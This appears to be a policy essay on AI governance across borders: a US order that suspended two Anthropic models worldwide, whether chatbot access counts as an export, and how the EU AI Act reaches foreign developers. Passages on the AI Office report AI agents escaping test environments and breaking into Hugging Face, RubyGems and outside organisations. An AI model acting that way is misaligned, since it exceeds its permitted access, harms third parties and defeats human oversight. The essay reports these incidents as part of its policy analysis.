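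Some people who want limits on China dislike these ones. A few days before the rule appeared, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) supported some restrictions but warned that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. Parekh argues that the American government had largely chosen the Malaysian route, and for good reasons. Chinese companies paid to use American chips that stayed in countries friendly to the United States. A Chinese developer that loses access to those chips has more reason to buy from Huawei, and its payments would then help Huawei improve the chips that American policy is trying to hold back.

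The early disruption also affects people the remote-access control was not aimed at. A Malaysian hospital group that ordered servers to read X-rays has no Chinese tenant and may need far fewer than 333 chips, but it also has to wait for a US licence because of the separate requirement for Malaysia.

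## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the United States withdraws a hosted model worldwide

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Within hours, nobody could use either model, including Americans. The department had almost treated a login as an export, which the chip rule of November 2026 avoids doing.

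Regulators in Rome and London had struggled to restrain foreign providers, but the American government could act directly against this provider's headquarters, managers and bank accounts. Other governments could only ask the United States to let the service resume.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

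Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. The government was worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to help attack computer systems. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

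Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening, though its older models kept working. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Organisations listed in an annex could use Mythos 5 again, as could foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first came back only for American organisations.

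In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future ones and report malicious activity (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026)). The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic had also retrained a filter that screens requests to Fable 5, and it acknowledges that the new version blocks harmless programming questions more often. A programmer in Lyon therefore got back a slightly more restrictive service, on terms that France had no part in negotiating.

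### Why an order about foreigners applied to everyone

Geoblocking would have dealt with only part of the order, because export law also covers foreign persons inside the United States. It defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. That includes a French student in Boston, whose internet address doesn't show that she is foreign. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship or permanent residency when they logged in.

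Yahoo had faced a milder version of the problem in 2000, when the French court gave it three months to comply and accepted an imperfect filter. The order to Anthropic took effect immediately and did not specify an acceptable error rate. The New Statesman (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Under those terms, shutting the model down for everyone was the safest way to comply.

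With more time, Anthropic could have asked customers for proof of citizenship, though many would have refused to send their passports to an AI company. The second letter avoided this problem by naming organisations that could let their staff use Mythos 5 regardless of nationality.

The shutdown also cut off people the letter did not cover. Defense One (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency, which employs only American citizens, lost access to Mythos 5.

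Recalls of physical products are never as quick or complete as this withdrawal, which left customers with only what the models had already written for them. Where customers used the models through another company's cloud, that company also had to cut off access. Amazon's cloud business announced the same evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC (2026)).

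When an authority recalls a toy, a sceptical laboratory can still find one and test whether it is as dangerous as the authority claims. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was so complete that outsiders who doubted the government's claim had no copy to test. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, lost access midway through its work, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

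### Is a chatbot's reply an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

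Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter cited. The first is a section of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

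Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a dentist in Toronto and an army officer in Beijing. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the statute required (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

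Even if the department may control the models, a licence is necessary only for an export, reexport or transfer. The letter relied partly on the concept of a deemed export. If an employer in Boston shows an engineer from France the controlled design of a jet engine, the law treats this as an export to France, although the design never leaves the building. The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, so the bureau has to identify something that Anthropic releases when a foreigner uses Claude. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, access to the running model, and the answers.

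The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them has the model. Anthropic probably makes a release if it lets a Canadian employee in San Francisco work directly with them. But a licence requirement for the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, and it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

Access is much harder to fit into the law. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to a chatbot and finds it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. The pending Remote Access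 Security Act and the bureau's old opinions on cloud computing also support this reading.

The government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. A rival in China might obtain much of Fable 5's ability this way without access to the weights. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this.

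One reply is that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the converted form that a computer runs. An American company may therefore give a finished program to a French engineer in Boston without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source. If the possibility of extraction doesn't make handing over a complete program a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving someone access to a chatbot a release, since chatbot users receive no program.

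That comparison helps foreigners inside the United States more than those outside, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The argument for a user in Lyon has to rest on the simpler point that Anthropic sends her only answers. Distillation is still a serious worry, but it takes a very large number of prompts, so it would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban that blocks even a single question about a landlord's letter.

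The model's answers might themselves be exports. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Mythos 5 gave a foreigner instructions for building such software, those instructions could count as technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released them. Rozenshtein thinks the law arguably covers such outputs.

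This is a better legal theory than the argument from access, but it doesn't match the letter, which names the two models without identifying the controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, but the bureau could reply that nobody can tell in advance which prompt will get past the safeguards, so it had to stop all of them. Whether that precaution was reasonable depends on how good the safeguards were.

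David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious flaw and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models on public sale could do everything in the demonstration. It later added that the department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

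Anthropic had another possible defence, though it is hard to reconcile with the first. The export rules do not cover software that is already in wide circulation, and Fable 5 was open to the public. But Anthropic had given the public only access to the software, not the software itself, and its argument that access is not an export depends on that difference.

Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers under another statute, does extend to some cloud services, including for customers in Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that the Commerce Department can use this power, and the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Rozenshtein, however, calls the framework at least plausible on its face. He is probably right about the weights, but the department was claiming a power over ordinary users' prompts that Congress had not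 clearly given it.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June, a small Anthropic customer asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 statute.

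Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)), but the claim is hard to believe because the model had been on sale for only three days. Legion's argument about the threat to any business that builds on a hosted model is stronger, because such a model can disappear without notice and the business may never learn why.

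The court never decided the case because Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. Anthropic was not a party, and it had good reasons to negotiate instead of suing. It wanted the models back quickly and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another such order could escape court review in the same way, because the provider would rather settle and a customer has little left to sue about once the service resumes.

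In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter beforehand and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so under this procedure the government consults more widely about granting a single licence than about imposing a worldwide licence requirement.

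Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a Democratic member, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that developers who decline the invitation risk having their models restricted.

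### What other countries lost

Few foreign businesses had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the loss of Mythos mattered more. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water, access to Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026)). The European Union was offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost the offer within days (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)).

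Britain spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption and reportedly heard there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few American providers.

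At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The talks on access were inconclusive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

One member of the House of Lords defended Washington by arguing that American companies had lost access to the models too. This was true for two weeks, but the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American.

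None of these governments had a legal way to get the service back. An order to keep serving their residents would have required Anthropic, which is headquartered in the United States, to break US law. Indonesia could block Grok through its own internet providers, but European governments could not have used theirs to restore access to Fable 5.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects the different lessons European researchers drew. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like these and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need to build its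 own models.

Röttger is probably right about the cost of competing, but a contract with the provider, which Legion had, offers little protection by itself. Europe could ask for a copy of the weights on a European server, where American officials could not switch the model off so easily. But sending weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, so the American government would have its best legal argument for refusing permission.

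People who have downloaded an open-weight model avoid this difficulty. Such a model may be less capable than a hosted one, though perhaps not by much for ordinary work. American export controls cannot withdraw the best Chinese models, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that these do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

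Allies still had uneven access after the order ended. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, but it did not have Mythos 5.1, the newer version Anthropic had by then. Britain's institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### From a letter to a statute

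Rozenshtein argued in June that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic wants this too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Congress may apply such rules to a foreign developer that serves Americans, but enforcing them against a company like DeepSeek would be harder.

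Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main power over a foreign developer would be to block a model. If the Act's definitions include developers abroad, the regulator could order DeepSeek to stop offering a dangerous model to Americans. If DeepSeek ignored the order, the regulator would need authority over app stores, cloud companies or internet providers to enforce it.

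Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Europe requires an assessment before a device goes on sale. The act could cover a Chinese chatbot from the day it became available to Americans, but the website could still open without approval. The requirement would be easier to enforce against an American cloud company that wanted to host the chatbot's model. If DeepSeek published the weights, Americans could download them before the regulator decided.

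The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. American evaluators could not enter an office in Hangzhou without China's consent, and the limits would be just as hard to enforce there. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. An American victim might win a case against a foreign developer in a US court and still be unable to collect the money. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

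Lutnick's June letter relied on export law, which restricts what leaves the country, so it does not show how the government could deal with a foreign chatbot. The government's separate power under Executive Order 13873 is a more natural starting point for a Chinese chatbot, because it is aimed at imports of information technology and services from foreign adversaries.

The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). All six companies are American, so the commitments do not cover foreign developers, even those with many American users.

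## The EU AI Act: product rules for models offered from abroad

The European Union already has a law with aims similar to those of the pending American bills. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 and has been able to enforce it against developers of powerful AI models since August 2026. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

The Act takes its main concepts from product law. They include placing on the market, conformity assessment, authorised representatives, withdrawal and recall, which also appear in the rules for a pocket translator from Shenzhen. But the Act applies several of them to models that stay on a server abroad.

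### When access counts as supply

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model with the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window.

Recital 97 in the preamble to the EU AI Act lists ways of placing a model on the market, including through an API, as a download or as a physical copy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds cloud services and integration into applications. A company in Seattle therefore places its model on the EU market when it first lets customers in the EU send prompts to it, even if the weights stay in America. European legislators treated access as a form of supply from the start, so they avoided the kind of dispute that arose in America over whether access to Claude was an export.

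Article 2 also covers AI systems abroad if their output is used in the Union. Without this rule, companies could evade the Act by sending work to contractors elsewhere, according to Recital 22. Suppose a bank in Lyon sends job applications to a firm in Bangalore, which uses AI software to rank the candidates and emails back a list. The Act applies to both the bank and the firm, even though the software never enters Europe.

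The reach of this rule is less clear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article from the law firm White & Case, points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while Article 2 says only "used". If a consultant in Boston has an AI system write a report for an American client, and the client forwards it to a colleague in Paris, the consultant is covered under Article 2's wording but not under the preamble's. Article 2 is binding, but a court might use the preamble to narrow it, because otherwise almost any document written with AI could bring its author under European law.

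### AI in products and AI used on its own

The strictest rules for AI systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The body that assesses the surgical robot also assesses the AI. A system can also be high-risk on its own because of its purpose, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, and in most of these cases the provider does the assessment itself.

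A general chatbot usually falls into neither group, although it must tell people that they are talking to an AI. The high-risk rules might not cover the toy bear Kumma either. A toy's AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and a language model that makes conversation may be neither. The EU's new toy regulation leaves AI mainly to the AI Act, so this could become a gap in the rules.

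In 2026, a law called the AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for systems used on their own and by a year for those in products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
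| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on telling users about AI and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
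| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems used on their own |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The December 2026 ban covers AI systems in general, so unlike British law in the Grok case, it doesn't depend on whether someone asked for the picture in a public post or a private chat.

### What the company in Seattle has to do

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm that comes from its advanced capabilities. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

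6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the weights the model uses at each step and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3 therefore used about a third of the threshold amount. We can assume the Seattle model, like today's leading models, is well above it.

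Critics doubt that computing is a good measure of danger. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators rely on it because it is easy to measure and because a general-purpose model's many uses have little else in common. They think the resulting rules are broad but shallow, and that laws should regulate uses instead. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or make repeated attempts. A capability that might otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴.

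The Commission can reduce this second problem by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. On the first problem, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a harm that a law on uses would reach too late. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and if it can, people can make such images wherever it is available. Rules on uses seem better for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on what an employer or bank does with the model's output.

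The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, the company must also meet the requirements in *Chapter V* of the EU AI Act to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because its model poses a systemic risk, it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

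Before launch, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the Union. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The representative must resign and tell the Office why if it has reason to think the company is breaching its obligations.

These rules are lighter than those for a surgical robot because no outside body has to approve the model before it is offered. Many providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, but companies may comply in other ways.

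If the Office suspects a breach, it can demand documents and then access to the model, through an API or the source code. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

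Withdrawal would be technically easy, because the company could geoblock Europe. But the Office depends on the company to do this, and the Act's penalty for refusing is a fine, whereas the American order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties.

### The AI Office's first months

The Office gained its enforcement powers in the summer. That July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, AI that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

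On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to be ready. Mätzler founded Prighter, the firm that DeepSeek appointed as its representative, so he has an interest in companies taking these duties seriously.

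Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* puts the number of companies at about thirty. The Office asked how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission then took a tougher tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily.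 The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal requests carry more legal weight because a misleading answer can bring a fine.

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, who thinks information requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a restriction could say it had shut the model down and was using another. Pandit wants regulators to specify remedies that prevent the next incident,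 such as keeping models off the internet until the company has solved the safety problem.

The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

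National authorities are further behind. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company provides both the chatbot and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities usually supervise a chatbot that a small firm builds on another company's model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority was their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites.

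### With an office in Dublin, and without one

The Act works best against a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which has staff in Ireland and sells to businesses across the Union. Under the EU treaties, a Commission fine is enforceable in every member state. If the company didn't pay, officials could collect from its European bank accounts without another trial over whether it owed the money. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, and a large company probably would.

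The same duties apply if the company in Seattle has European customers but no staff, office or money in Europe. However, the Commission may have as much trouble collecting a fine as Ofcom has had.

The Office can also put pressure on the company through its business customers. A software firm in Milan that builds a CV-sorting tool on the Seattle model needs the company's documentation to meet its own duties. The firm can report the company through a channel the Office has opened for such firms, or switch to a competitor. This pressure is weaker on a company whose free chatbot has mostly private users, such as DeepSeek.

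Authorities may also be able to have a chatbot's website blocked. The EU's 2019 market-surveillance regulation, which applies to AI systems, lets them order internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else will remove a serious risk. Legislators had mainly online shops in mind, and blocking the website would not necessarily stop businesses from using the model through an API.

A foreign provider that obeys the Act can have few duties under it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to R1 until August 2027. Even then, R1's open licence should exempt DeepSeek from the duties to keep technical documentation and appoint a representative, provided the Commission doesn't classify R1 as a systemic risk. DeepSeek would get neither the delay nor these exemptions for a new model trained with several times as much computing power.

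### The model that Europeans never use

A company can avoid the model duties by keeping its model out of the EU, as some have openly done. Meta's licences for several Llama models that handle both images and text did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another business builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that business takes on the duties of the model's provider.

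The Act is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Suppose the Seattle company has a more capable model that it uses only in its own offices, to write code and design the next model. Under Article 2, the duties of model providers apply to those that place a model on the Union market, which the company has not done with this one.

The preamble gives some support to the view that the Act covers such models anyway. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but not if it poses a systemic risk. This does not establish that every powerful internal model is covered. The preamble passage describes a provider that builds a model into a system it then offers or puts into service, and a preamble cannot remove Article 2's requirement of a link with the Union.

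A narrower argument rests on the Commission's guidance, which also counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service. The secret model probably counts if it screens every prompt that users in Lyon send to the company's public chatbot. The argument is much weaker if the model only helps researchers design the chatbot's successor. It fails if the company sells nothing in Europe, because there is then no European service for the model to be essential to.

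The rule on output doesn't solve the problem either. It applies to AI systems, not to models as such, so it doesn't trigger the duties to assess systemic risk. The results of the company's experiments also stay in Seattle if everything goes as planned.

The incidents of 2026 showed that tests of AI agents can go wrong. An agent being tested in Seattle could break into a hospital's computers in Lyon even if the company had never offered a service to anyone in France. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the testing incidents. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an unplanned escape does not fit that definition well.

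The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers must control systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this and calls the Act "product legislation" focused on entry to the market.

The Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because the Office could hardly assess the model's risks without asking how the company trained and tested it. The reading is much less convincing for a model that never reaches the market, because nothing the company does with that model clearly triggers the duties.

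This gap comes from the Act's origins in product law. A prototype toaster in a Shenzhen laboratory cannot start a fire in Lyon, so the EU risks little by leaving it unregulated until somebody ships it to Europe. However, a model connected to the internet can do damage in France before anyone sells it there.

French criminal law would apply to the break-in at the hospital, but hacking offences generally require intent, and the company could say that it never meant its agent to leave the test. The AI Office could also question the company about its other models if any were on sale in Europe, but a laboratory with no European customers would have little reason to reply. Their European sales may be why the Office could press OpenAI and Anthropic for answers despite the dispute over testing.

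### Is the European market large enough?

Defenders of the Act often rely on what the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so companies accept its rules, and many then follow the same rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this works for AI. Doubters note that privacy law made companies rebuild their databases, and keeping a second, weaker system for other countries then made little sense. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans, at little extra cost. The other side answers that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice concern the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide standard for the companies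 that sign it.

Each argument holds for different duties. A company cannot protect its model weights from theft for the EU market alone, and tests for dangerous abilities give the same information wherever its customers live. But it can publish a training summary for one market or add filters for one country, as X promised to do with Grok. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and testing, which also matter most for catastrophic risks.

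Companies have sometimes delayed offering AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, about two months after most other countries. Meta did not bring its AI assistant to the EU until March 2025, and Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until that spring. These delays mainly concerned privacy or competition law and came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to it. The companies eventually launched their products, which suggests that the market is worth some trouble. But the delays also showed that companies can keep Europeans waiting, which weakens the EU's threat to take a model off the market if its provider might be willing to leave anyway.

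Pressure from Washington makes the threat riskier for the Commission. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that European technology rules worked abroad in the past partly because few politicians were paying attention. On this view, governments without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

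The delays to the high-risk rules fit Leicht's argument, though European companies had also lobbied for delay. But the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for models, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Such requests are easy to send, so they are weak evidence of whether the Commission would impose a large fine on an American company during a trade dispute.

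Europe would also hurt itself by withdrawing a leading model. Its businesses and hospitals would lose the service, as they did for other reasons in June 2026, while competitors elsewhere kept it. Withdrawal therefore makes sense only when keeping the model available is more dangerous than losing it. For ordinary breaches, a fine is a more credible threat because customers can keep using the model.

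### What smaller markets can do

Countries with less purchasing power than the EU have more trouble making companies comply. Schwab and colleagues compared 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still have some influence over how companies sell and use AI. These "middle powers" include the EU and less wealthy countries such as Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. In each one, the researchers looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain capabilities or uses, and reporting serious incidents.

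Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated. Duties usually applied to businesses that use AI, online platforms or firms that a regulator already supervised. The prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities often have to wait for somebody to misuse a system before they can act.

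The study is a working paper that records the position on 30 July 2026. Counting provisions is also a poor way to measure their importance, since a single strict rule can matter more than ten vague ones. The pattern is still plausible, because Kenya can regulate a hospital in Nairobi much more easily than a laboratory in California.

Some of these governments have set up institutes to test models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on its findings, and developers can refuse access or delay it. South Korea has gone further towards giving its officials someone to hold responsible. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won (around $20,000), a negligible amount for a large company.

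A group of countries could have more bargaining power than one country alone. According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), companies face a fragmented market if each government sets its own strict rules, but can move to more lenient places if the rules differ in strictness. Clubs of countries with similar interests could agree on common rules, although Lancieri expects competition over AI to push some governments towards isolation. A club could start with a modest step, such as a single incident-reporting form that a developer sends to all members. To avoid the form, a developer would then have to give up several markets instead of one.

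Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

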